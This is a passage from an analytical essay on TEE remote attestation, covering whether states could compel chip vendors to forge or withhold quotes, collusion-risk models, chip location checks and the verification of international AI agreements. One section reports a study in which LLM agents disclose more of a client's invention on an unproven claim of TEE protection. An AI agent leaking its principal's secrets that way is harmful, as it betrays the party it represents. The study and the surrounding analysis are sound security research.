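Trask and colleagues offer a better defence, that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude and neither has much reason to. This works well against commercial cheating, but a state can order both companies to collude. In Trask and colleagues' pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, NVIDIA made the GPU, and Singapore's AI safety institute was one of the evaluators. If Singapore had been worried about the US government, the two companies' separate interests would not have reassured it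 much.

The state must also get the forged quote to A, so it needs help from B's company or its cloud operator, or control of the network between A and B.

### Premise 2: the power to order it

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and AWS are all American, so US law matters most. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are necessary to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

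In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The order required Apple to write a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes, and to sign it so that it would run only on that phone. A chip vendor that signed dishonest firmware for B's chip would be doing almost the same thing.

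Apple refused publicly. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The government dropped the case in March, after somebody else had unlocked the phone. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge had ruled that the Act did not authorise such orders. No higher court ruled on either case, so it is still unsettled whether the Act authorises them. An order under the Act also requires an underlying legal proceeding, such as a search warrant application, which makes the Act more useful to police than to intelligence agencies.

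The case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, is a closer parallel to a government demanding a chip vendor's root keys. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections, because the FBI wanted to monitor one user. The owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered the key on paper in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He then closed the company, and a gag order stopped him from explaining why. An appeals court upheld the penalty without deciding whether the government may demand such keys.

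For espionage, the government would use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which works in secret. Section 702 lets it direct "electronic communication service providers" to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the programme each year but does not approve each target. Cloud companies such as AWS, which holds the keys for Nitro quotes, clearly qualify as providers, but a company that only makes chips may not. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The change was aimed at data centres, and applying it to a server that issues certificates would stretch its meaning. The 2024 law was set to expire in April 2026, so the current definition depends on what Congress has enacted since.

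An older part of the same Act applies more readily to a chip vendor. When the court approves surveillance of a particular foreign agent, it can order a "specified person" to provide technical assistance and keep it secret. Nobody has tested in public whether signing a false quote would count as technical assistance.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to remain able to remove encryption it has applied. The operator must not reveal the notice. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice, asking for access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers the next month. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that a new notice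 covered only British users.

The definition of an operator is broad enough to cover cloud companies, but probably not a company that only sells processors. Arm is British, but an order to Arm would currently achieve little because its licensees hold any keys that exist.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 has the broadest wording. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law does not mention forged signatures or backdoors, and Huawei has cited a law firm's opinion that the law gives no power to order backdoors. But companies have no public procedure for contesting a demand, as Apple did. The law matters most for vendors that keep their keys in China, such as Huawei Cloud, whose enclave attestations chain to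 its own root. Intel and AMD have staff in China, but the law would give Beijing little power over keys in the United States.

A state can also get what it wants from a vendor without issuing an order. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make a flawed random number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening any product. The US government has owned almost 10 per cent of Intel since August 2025. The stake came without a board seat, but Intel has an obvious interest in keeping the government content.

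Premise 2 is therefore likely but legally untested. A court could well refuse to order a forgery, and the vendor would have good arguments against such an order. But a vendor might cooperate without one.

### Premise 3: compliance and silence

Getting caught forging quotes might not ruin a chip vendor's business. The best evidence is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought in 1970, as the Washington Post and the broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. The company sold sound machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to others, which shows that a vendor can also choose its victims. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and newspapers later reported his suspicions about the machines, but the company stayed in business until 2018. Customers who lost faith in Intel or AMD would have even fewer alternatives than Crypto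 AG's customers had.

A second objection is that too many insiders would know about such an order for it to stay secret. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave US intelligence copies of international telegrams, and very few of their employees knew. Other secrets came out faster. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, exposed NSA equipment in one of the company's buildings, and the press reported the British notice to Apple within weeks.

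Both of those leaks concerned systems for reading many people's communications. Forging a single quote would involve far fewer people, and the number would depend on the vendor's internal controls. If its hardware security modules require several employees in different departments to approve each unusual operation, a government order is harder to hide. Intel and AMD have not published enough about their controls to show how many people would have to be involved.

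Even when a company fights a secret order, the public may not learn the details for years. Yahoo fought a surveillance order in a secret court in 2007 and 2008, faced the threat of fines of $250,000 a day, and lost. The public learned the details in 2014.

Finally, a state would have easier ways to defeat attestation than compelling the vendor. It could send officers into a data centre on its own territory and extract a key cheaply, as Chuang and colleagues did. It could also attack the connection between client and server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. His team tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine.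 The protocol checks which software the server runs, but not whether it is the server the client meant to reach. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

If this objection is right, an order to the vendor is less likely, but A is no safer, because the easier routes work too. A can block some of them by insisting on a particular chip, current firmware and trustworthy custody. If B's server is in a guarded building in a country the state cannot reach, the vendor may be the state's best remaining route. A therefore depends more on the vendor's ability to resist as it takes its other precautions more carefully.

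### Premise 4: a target that does not notice

A would probably notice nothing during the deal. Comparing the quote with one saved from an earlier deal might expose a forgery by NVIDIA, but it would give only weak evidence of one by Intel and would not expose one by AMD.

A has a better chance of detecting the attack after the deal, provided B's company is honest. If the state sits on the network between them and poses as B, A still expects B's half of the bargain, which B will not deliver without a valid quote from A. The state then has to forge A's quote as well, or the deal fails and the two companies start asking questions. If A runs on an AMD chip and B on an Intel chip, the state has to compel both vendors. The companies could also expose the intruder by comparing their saved quotes over a separate channel, though the state would already have A's data.

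If B's company is helping the state, A has no honest party to compare with. In that case, premise 4 is almost certainly true for AMD and likely true for Intel.

The conclusion that attestation gives "no assurance" against the state is reasonable only when the state has B's cooperation and can compel the vendor, and the vendor can calculate B's device key. Attestation still protects A from B's company acting alone and from states that cannot compel the vendor. A's company should ask which government would want its data enough to go to this trouble, and whether that government is also the vendor's.

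### What European agencies conclude

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, accepts most of this argument. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) lists four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last group includes attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers". ANSSI points out that the technology relies on the manufacturer being honest, so state-level attacks on the supply chain are out of scope. The supply chain includes the factory that makes the chips, so if secrets pass through a factory outside the vendor's home country, the government there may also have influence.

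The paper also reports that no platform had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. No evaluation profile for this use existed. The Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise concluded in 2025 that users have to trust the hardware supplier.

France's SecNumCloud label certifies clouds for sensitive work, and its section 19.6 requires protection from non-European law, partly through limits on foreign ownership. ANSSI found that confidential computing alone does not meet that section, so an American cloud company cannot earn the label just by enabling TEEs.

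Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published less on attestation itself. Its *Fragenkatalog, hier* (2019), a set of answers to a parliamentary committee, describes heavy dependence on the United States, especially for software, and on China, especially for hardware. Attestation does not fit that division, because American vendors hold the hardware keys for most European servers. SC Media reports that the BSI now questions whether confidential computing delivers digital sovereignty (a state's control over the technology it relies on), but does not give the agency's reasons.

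The doubts are justified for an American chip in an American company's cloud, since one government could order both companies to cooperate. They are weaker for an American chip in a European company's data centre. The US government could still make the vendor forge a quote, but it would also need someone in Europe to run the false machine or divert the traffic. Confidential computing therefore adds some protection in a European-owned data centre, but it cannot replace European ownership.

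### Orders to withhold

A state can also order a vendor to stop certifying genuine machines. Such an order is much easier to get than an order to forge, because sanctions and export controls are public and routine, and companies are used to obeying them. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to anyone on the sanctions list, and issuing certificates for a listed company's server could plausibly count as a service.

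Intel and AMD stopped selling to Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but the report became a standard example in the European debate.

How soon an order would take effect on B depends on the vendor's design:

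| Vendor | What it could do | How long B's quotes might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Revoke B's PCK certificates | Up to 30 days, while verifiers use stored lists |
| Intel | Refuse new PCK certificates | Until A requires firmware for which B has no certificate |
| AMD | Refuse new VCEK certificates | Up to seven years for a certificate that B has saved |
| NVIDIA | Report B's GPU as revoked | About a day |
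| AWS Nitro | Stop certifying B's signing keys | About three hours |

Blocking B's country from a vendor's website would achieve less, because A could fetch the certificates and lists from its own network. AMD's design gives B the most protection here, if B downloads the certificates for its current and next firmware versions in advance.

A government can stop any deal that depends on fresh attestation by compelling the vendor to withhold a certificate. This does not damage A's data, and unlike a forged quote, it cannot be hidden from B.

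### The US Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to use attestation to find smuggled chips. US rules restrict sales of advanced GPUs to China, and smugglers often get round them by buying the chips through companies in other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one proposed check. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

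greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay.

Location checks depend on the GPU's device key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on a computer near the server, which would then answer for a chip in China. If NVIDIA kept copies of device keys, NVIDIA or anyone who stole the copies could do the same. The checks would give smugglers a new reason to attack the keys that A relies on.

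The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported chips, is not law as of early December 2026. Sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

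The amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June (Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centres. The mechanism could be a timed location check, an on-site inspection, or a periodic "attestation", which here means a company's statement that it still has all its chips. The amendment excludes ordinary processors, so it does not cover Intel's and AMD's CPU chains. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely), but it does not forbid vendors to build one.

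Huizenga's text would also let the department record each exported chip's location and current user. Those records would help smuggling investigators, but a government planning a forgery could also use them to choose which chip to impersonate.

The industry's main trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements but never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, so that withholding a good attestation would also block use of the chip.

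On 30 November, without waiting for the law to require it, NVIDIA announced that certain cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Its chief executive was about to face Congress over alleged smuggling. The software can track processors for US government audits, and NVIDIA lists attestation among its functions. This is a recent case of a government getting a vendor's help through pressure alone, though the help is public and involves no false statement.

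### China's questions to NVIDIA

China raised the opposite worry, that Washington might already be able to control American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed to comply with US export rules for China. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims by American experts that NVIDIA could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation and documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

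NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them, because hackers would eventually find and use them. NVIDIA repeated its denial when it introduced its location software, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*.

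Fleet Intelligence does not contradict these denials, since the customer installs it on the server and can see it there. But a Chinese company that rents GPUs from a foreign cloud now has more reason to expect American audits than it did in 2025.

The dispute was about what is inside the chip, but much of a vendor's power over attestation comes from its own servers. Even if NVIDIA's GPUs have no kill switch, a government could order the company to report B's GPU as revoked. Every verifier that requested a fresh status would then reject the GPU, although it would still work.

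## One vendor between two rivals

A and B use attestation because their companies do not trust each other, but both then have to trust a chip vendor. Descriptions of the technology often leave this out. Every participant in Thijsman and colleagues' shared virtual machine has to trust AMD, even if, as they write, the machine removes the need for participants to trust each other.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) claims, more carefully, that privacy fails only if the hardware maker and the platform's operator both fail. This holds up well when a neutral cloud company runs the server. But if B's company runs it, A must assume that the operator may cheat, so only the vendor's honesty protects A.

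A is usually still better off trusting the vendor than trusting B's company. The vendor normally has no stake in the deal and has a large business to lose, while B's company has an obvious motive to cheat. How far A can rely on the vendor depends on what A could lose and what someone else could gain from a forged quote.

### How much risk A can accept

Suppose A has received a valid quote from B. Let R be what A gets if both sides keep to the deal, S what A ends up with if it delivers and B cheats, and P what A gets with no deal. Let e be the chance that the quote is forged. If it is genuine, B is running the agreed program and will deliver. A should therefore deal if

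(1 − e)R + eS ≥ P

which is the same as

e ≤ (R − P) / (R − S)

With R = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, A can accept a chance of forgery of up to 2/3, because being cheated leaves it only one unit worse off than staying out. If A is handing over trade secrets that its company could not survive losing, S might be −100. The limit then drops to 2/103, or about 0.019.

The same formula shows whether attestation is worth using. Suppose A thinks that B, without attestation, would cheat 5 per cent of the time. With S = 0, A can deal without any TEE. With S = −100, A would lose 2.15 on average and should refuse. Attestation makes that deal worthwhile only if it brings the risk of cheating below 1.9 per cent, so cutting it to 3 per cent would not be enough.

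Nobody can measure e, which has to cover extracted keys, bribed employees, government orders and a dishonest vendor. A's company would have to believe that all of these together spoil fewer than about one in 50 such deals. That seems reasonable for a current chip in a neutral, guarded building, but not for a Milan server on B's premises, because B's company could probably extract the device secret itself.

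The value of e also depends on the stakes, not just on the chip. A forgery costs money and carries risk, so people will mostly attempt one when the potential gain is large, which is also when S is worst for A.

### When forging pays

A similar inequality describes the vendor's choice. Let G be its gain from a forgery, p the chance that somebody detects it, and L what detection would cost the vendor in lost sales, lawsuits and prosecutions. If the vendor cares only about money, forging pays when

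(1 − p)G > pL

If L is $50 billion, forging pays only when the gain exceeds about $5.6 billion at p = 0.1, or about $0.5 billion at p = 0.01. Few private deals are worth that much, so the vendor's own interest protects most of them. The protection weakens as p falls, however, and A would hardly ever notice a forged AMD quote. At p = 0.001, the threshold is only about $50 million.

An employee has far less to lose than the company. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) warns that one malicious employee at an outside manufacturer can compromise a component that ends up in many products. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee values a career and freedom at $5 million:

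| Who decides to forge | L | Threshold at p = 0.1 | Threshold at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | $50 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| One employee | $5 million | $560,000 | $50,000 |

Even an ordinary deal could be worth enough for B's company to pay a bribe of that size. The vendor's internal controls may therefore matter more to A than its reputation. If a forgery needs three employees, B's company has to bribe all three, and any one could report the offer.

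A government can make forging more attractive to the vendor by punishing refusal. If refusing costs the vendor F, then forging pays when (1 − p)G + F > pL. With L = $50 billion and p = 0.01, a vendor that gained nothing from the forgery would still do better to comply once F passed about $0.5 billion. L might also be smaller under such coercion, since the vendor could tell its customers that it had no choice.

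### Published models of deals in imperfect TEEs

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies TEEs to an old problem in economics. An inventor has to describe an idea in order to sell it, but an investor who has heard the idea can use it without paying. In the paper's baseline model, the inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns what he can from the idea on his own.

Their solution puts an agent for each side inside a TEE. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent judges it, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything. Suppose an idea is worth 10 with the investor's backing and 4 without. The agents split the extra 6 equally, so the inventor gets 7 instead of 4 and the investor gets 3 instead of nothing. Stephenson and colleagues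 also find that when agents make mistakes, a cap on the investor's budget and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the gain.

All this assumes that the TEE keeps the idea in. Because attackers sometimes break TEEs, Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a valuable secret among several of them, each with a different provider. Any k providers can reconstruct the secret together, while fewer than k learn nothing. If k providers collude, each takes an equal share of the secret's value V, and each pays a penalty C if somebody detects the conspiracy, which happens with probability q. Collusion does not pay if

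(1 − q)V/k ≤ qC

With k = 1 this is the vendor's inequality again, with V in place of G and C in place of L.

Stephenson and colleagues give an example with five providers, any three of which could collude. They assume that a breach by one provider has a 0.005 chance of being detected and that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect, which gives 0.044 for three. They estimate that the confidential computing business is worth $37.5 billion, so a provider with a fifth of it would lose $7.5 billion if caught. On these figures, a secret worth up to about $1 billion is safe. The owner of a more valuable idea should reveal only a billion dollars' worth of it, which helps only if that part makes sense on its own. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

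Most of that billion comes from the assumption that three separate companies have to conspire. With one company, the same figures give a protected value of only about $38 million. The model also does not account for who made the providers' chips. If all five providers ran Intel servers, someone at Intel could in principle forge quotes for three fake TEEs when the inventor handed out the pieces of the secret. The forger would need to control the network but would not need an accomplice among the providers.

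Stephenson and colleagues also expect a breach to leave traces, such as damaged microcode or entries in the platform's logs. That is plausible when a provider attacks a TEE on its own server. But a vendor that signs a false quote on its own computers leaves no traces on anyone else's machine, so even 0.005 may be too high here.

Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEE-BFT*, are more pessimistic about the hardware but arrive at a far larger sum. They assume that physical access is enough to extract a TEE's secrets, and ask only whether the cloud companies with that access would risk using it. They set the chance of detection at 15 per cent, based on a study of how often the authorities catch price-fixing cartels in a year. They put the loss to a company that is caught at $135 billion, by applying the typical 7.5 per cent fall in share price after a data breach to a company worth $1.8 trillion.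 They also assume that conspirators could capture only 6 per cent of the value the system protects before anybody reacted. With three colluders out of five, the system can then protect about $1.19 trillion.

That figure does not apply to A. The 6 per cent suits secrets that yield profit gradually, such as advance knowledge of share trades. Someone who steals A's trade secrets has all of them at once, and the same calculation without the 6 per cent limit gives about $71 billion. The baseline also assumes that every provider has as much to lose as the largest, although Shamis and colleagues themselves show that conspirators would recruit the providers with the least to lose. They suggest a distribution in which the second-largest provider has half as much at stake as the largest, the third a third, and so on, which reduces the $1.19 trillion to about $400 billion.

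| Assumptions | Colluders needed | Chance of detection | Loss for each | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues, example | 3 | 4.4% | $7.5 billion | $1 billion |
| The same with one provider | 1 | 0.5% | $7.5 billion | $38 million |
| Shamis and colleagues, baseline | 3 | 15% | $135 billion | $1.19 trillion |
| The same if thieves take everything at once | 3 | 15% | $135 billion | $71 billion |
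| One chip vendor | 1 | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

By the 7.5 per cent rule, a loss of $50 billion would fit a vendor worth about $670 billion.

The conspiracies in these models are also hard to start. Shamis and colleagues find that "nobody joins" is always a stable outcome, because a provider gains nothing by joining unless enough others do, and every approach to another provider risks exposure. A single vendor doesn't have to recruit anyone, so if A relies on one vendor, it loses this protection as well as the protection of an attack needing more colluders.

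### Whether an agent acts on a valid quote

So far A has weighed its evidence sensibly. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do the same. They had ten models play the inventor's agent, with ten inventions to sell, and ran each case five times. In some runs they told the model that it was inside a TEE, and in some they also gave it a tool that reported whether attestation had passed. Another model then scored how much of the invention the agent gave away, from 0 to 1.

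| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed attestation. After a successful one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as before, while GPT-4o disclosed about 71 per cent less. On average, a claim without proof, which anyone could type, raised disclosure six times as much as the proof did.

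The tool did not return real quotes, and newer, more capable models may do better. But A's company does not need to rely on a model's judgement. Ordinary code can check the quote and withhold the data until the quote passes, under a policy that people set before the negotiation.

### Equal trust and one-sided influence

Even if both companies trust the vendor equally, they may not both want to deal. Suppose each puts the chance of forgery at 0.05. A is handing over its secrets, with S = −100 and a limit of 0.019. B is handing over only a payment. If its S is −1, and its R and P are the same as A's, its limit is 0.5, so B accepts and A refuses. Having A share less sensitive data might save the deal more easily than using a better chip.

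A is worse off if B's company can influence the vendor and A's cannot. B's government might have jurisdiction over the vendor, or B's company might be one of its largest customers. A's quote is still good evidence because A's company cannot get one forged, but B's quote no longer is. A therefore has to run the agreed program, while B can run something else. If the true chance of forgery were 0.3 and A dealt without knowing it, A would lose about 28 on average with S = −100.

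To deceive A, B needs influence over the maker of B's own chip. Suppose A runs on an AMD processor and B on an Intel one. B's company could obtain a forged quote if it had influence over Intel. Influence over AMD would let it do other damage, such as having AMD withhold A's certificates. It might also get AMD to sign firmware that leaks A's data, but somebody would still have to install the firmware on A's server.

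Even with the vendor's help, a forger has to act before A sends its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could add a fake TEE to a network, but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of one already running. If the vendor starts forging quotes today, that does not by itself expose data A sent to B's genuine TEE last year.

Influence over the vendor can also hurt B. If A knows about it, A will refuse the deal, and B gets P instead of R. B's company might well prefer to be unable to cheat, but it couldn't prove that it was, since no quote can rule out a secret arrangement. The company profits from its influence only with partners who don't know about it.

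### The vendor as a party

A vendor may also run one of the agents. The pilot by Trask and colleagues came close to this, because Google ran the cloud and owned the model that outside evaluators were testing. The design has each party check the quote for itself against the chip maker's certificates, but in the pilot the parties relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of Google's operating system image, because a build takes private signing keys as inputs, and they could not inspect some of the model's code.

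The evaluators accepted this, and the vendor's inequality suggests that they were right to. Cheating would have given Google a look at some test questions and put its reputation as a cloud company at risk. But the evaluators were relying on Google's lack of a motive more than on cryptography. If the result of such a test decided whether a company could release a model worth billions, the same arrangement would be much weaker because the motive would be much stronger.

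The problem is worse when one of the parties is itself a chip vendor. If AMD's own agent negotiated with A from an AMD server, its quote would add very little to AMD's word, because AMD could forge it. AMD would keep the whole gain from a forgery without having to arrange a bribe, and p would also be lower because no outsider would know. AMD could still rely on A's quote. A should ask for AMD's agent to run on another company's chip, in a data centre that AMD does not control.

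### A deal that outlasts the chip

The limit on e applies to the whole deal, and risk accumulates over time. Suppose the chance that somebody becomes able to forge B's quotes is 0.5 per cent a year. Over n years the chance is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes 0.019 in a little under four years. With S = 0 and a limit of 2/3, passing the limit would take more than 200 years.

The yearly chance will probably rise as well, because attackers can carry on after the vendor stops servicing the chips, and second-hand chips become cheap enough to take apart for practice. The vendor also has less to lose over a product it no longer sells, so L falls along with the price.

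B's company might promise to use A's data for one purpose only and to delete it after ten years, which is longer than its servers would last. The agreed program would have to move to newer hardware, handing its keys only to a TEE that passes attestation under rules written at the start. Those rules cannot list the right firmware versions for chips that do not exist yet. The companies could appoint somebody to update the rules, but A would then also have to trust that party not to approve a machine that leaks A's data.

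### Chips made by one of two rival states

Two companies can usually find a neutral chip vendor, but the United States and China cannot easily do so because the vendors with the most widely used attestation are all American. This problem comes up in research on how states could verify agreements about AI, such as a promise not to deploy a powerful model before testing it.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, and only four would use checks built into the chips. Concentrated manufacturing is a weakness for attestation, but it helps inspectors. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory.

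Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, one of which uses the chips' own security features. They think this one could show the most about what a chip is doing, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. They raise the same worries that A has about a vendor's keys, firmware signatures and reference values when a state distrusts the chip's designer, as China might distrust an American one. They add that the design itself may contain a backdoor, so checking that the chip matches the design is not enough.

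One proposal for obtaining the reference values is for the two states to emulate a proper start-up together and record the hashes, possibly using confidential computing to keep each side's code private. This would be safe only on hardware that the checking state already has other reasons to trust. To find backdoors, inspectors could strip randomly chosen chips layer by layer and scan them under an electron microscope. If existing chips turned out to be too weak, replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

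Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also expect states to accept commercial designs only as a stopgap, because vendors design for less determined attackers and hurry to release products. Even an open design might contain a subtle weakness, and they mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA weakened two US encryption standards. They would prefer a design that rival states develop or review together.

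They would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. Sampling is useful for an agreement about training large models, which takes thousands of chips. It gives A almost no protection, because B needs only one tampered chip, which has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample.

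Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without a chip that both sides trust. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Their proposed device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and records a hash of everything that passes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, but it can later pick some and require the operator to send the original data to a separate facility for checking. An optical splitter, which contains no processor, lets the operator watch what the inspectors receive. If the operator had falsified one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would expose it with 96 per cent probability.

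The facility needs computers that the inspecting state trusts, so the checking stage again depends on trusted hardware. Cankaya and colleagues refer to a proposal to run those checks under attestation. The device would also help A too late, because it could show what B's data centre had sent and received only afterwards, and A has to know which program B is running before it hands anything over.

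### Nuclear inspectors and the other side's equipment

Arms control has faced this problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead needs an instrument, and somebody has to supply it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *authentication* from *certification*. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that the instrument works and that the inspected country, called the host, has not tampered with it. In certification, the host makes sure that the instrument is safe and does not record or transmit secrets. The two conflict because each side would like to be the last to handle the instrument.

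The equipment rules in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026, favoured the host. Inspectors had to send any equipment of their own 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it, with the inspector present, and kept it in storage between uses. To authenticate it, inspectors could do little more than check that the detectors responded to a test source. This was tolerable because the treaty allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

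China may have to authenticate or certify an American AI chip, depending on whose agent runs on it. If an American agent uses a quote from the chip to prove itself to a Chinese agent, the host has supplied the instrument, so China has to authenticate it. If a Chinese agent runs on the chip, China is the host and the other side has supplied the equipment, so China has to certify it. China raised a certification concern in 2025 when it questioned NVIDIA about back doors. The United States has much less to worry about in both cases, so this is one-sided influence between states.

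Nuclear researchers have found two main ways round the problem. One is to make spare copies of the instrument. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspectors supply several and let the host take apart all but two, which they then use interchangeably. The other is to make the instrument simple enough to inspect. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, an old processor with about 4,200 transistors. Its designers had no reason to expect its use on warheads, and so no reason to sabotage it for that purpose. Kütt and Glaser wrote that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted system.

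In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) went further and removed all digital electronics from the measurement, because current inspection techniques cannot rule out hidden logic among a chip's millions of transistors. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might reveal secrets. In tests it distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium. The researchers concede that somebody could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping.

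Neither method transfers well to attestation. A 6502 could hold a signing key, but it could not measure what a GPU with billions of transistors is doing, so the measurement would still come from the GPU. Taking apart spare copies can help detect altered circuits, but it cannot reveal whether the vendor kept a copy of the device secret, because the chip is physically the same either way. To guard against that, inspectors would need a chip that creates its own key after the inspection, and a certificate for that key from someone other than the vendor.

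Past treaties mostly avoided the difficulty. Kowitt and colleagues explain that the United States and Russia verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because missiles and bombers were a fair proxy for nuclear strength and checking them revealed fewer secrets. States could do something similar with AI by counting large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find those above about 10 megawatts. Companies A and B have no such proxy, because a server looks the same from outside whichever program it runs.

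## Relying on several vendors or a jointly controlled root

A and B have to trust some hardware, but it need not all come from one maker. Their companies could rely on several vendors, have outsiders check the vendor, or switch to chips whose keys no single party controls.

### Requiring several vendors to agree

Suppose B's company runs the agreed program on three machines: one with an Intel processor, one with an AMD processor, and one in AWS's Nitro Enclaves, whose quotes chain to AWS's own root key. A sends all three the same input and acts only if every quote passes and the answers match.

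Assume that B's company has a 0.02 chance of getting a forged quote past each vendor's attestation, and that these chances are independent. Then:

all three fail = 0.02³ = 0.000008

at least two fail = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

Suppose there is also a 0.01 chance of a flaw that all three vendors share and that defeats every machine at once. The earlier figures then apply only in the other 99 per cent of cases, so the chance that all three fail becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008, or about 0.01.

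| A's rule | What has to fail | Independent failures only | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one vendor | That vendor | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| Accept a majority of three | At least two | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| Require all three to agree | All three | 0.000008 | 0.010 |

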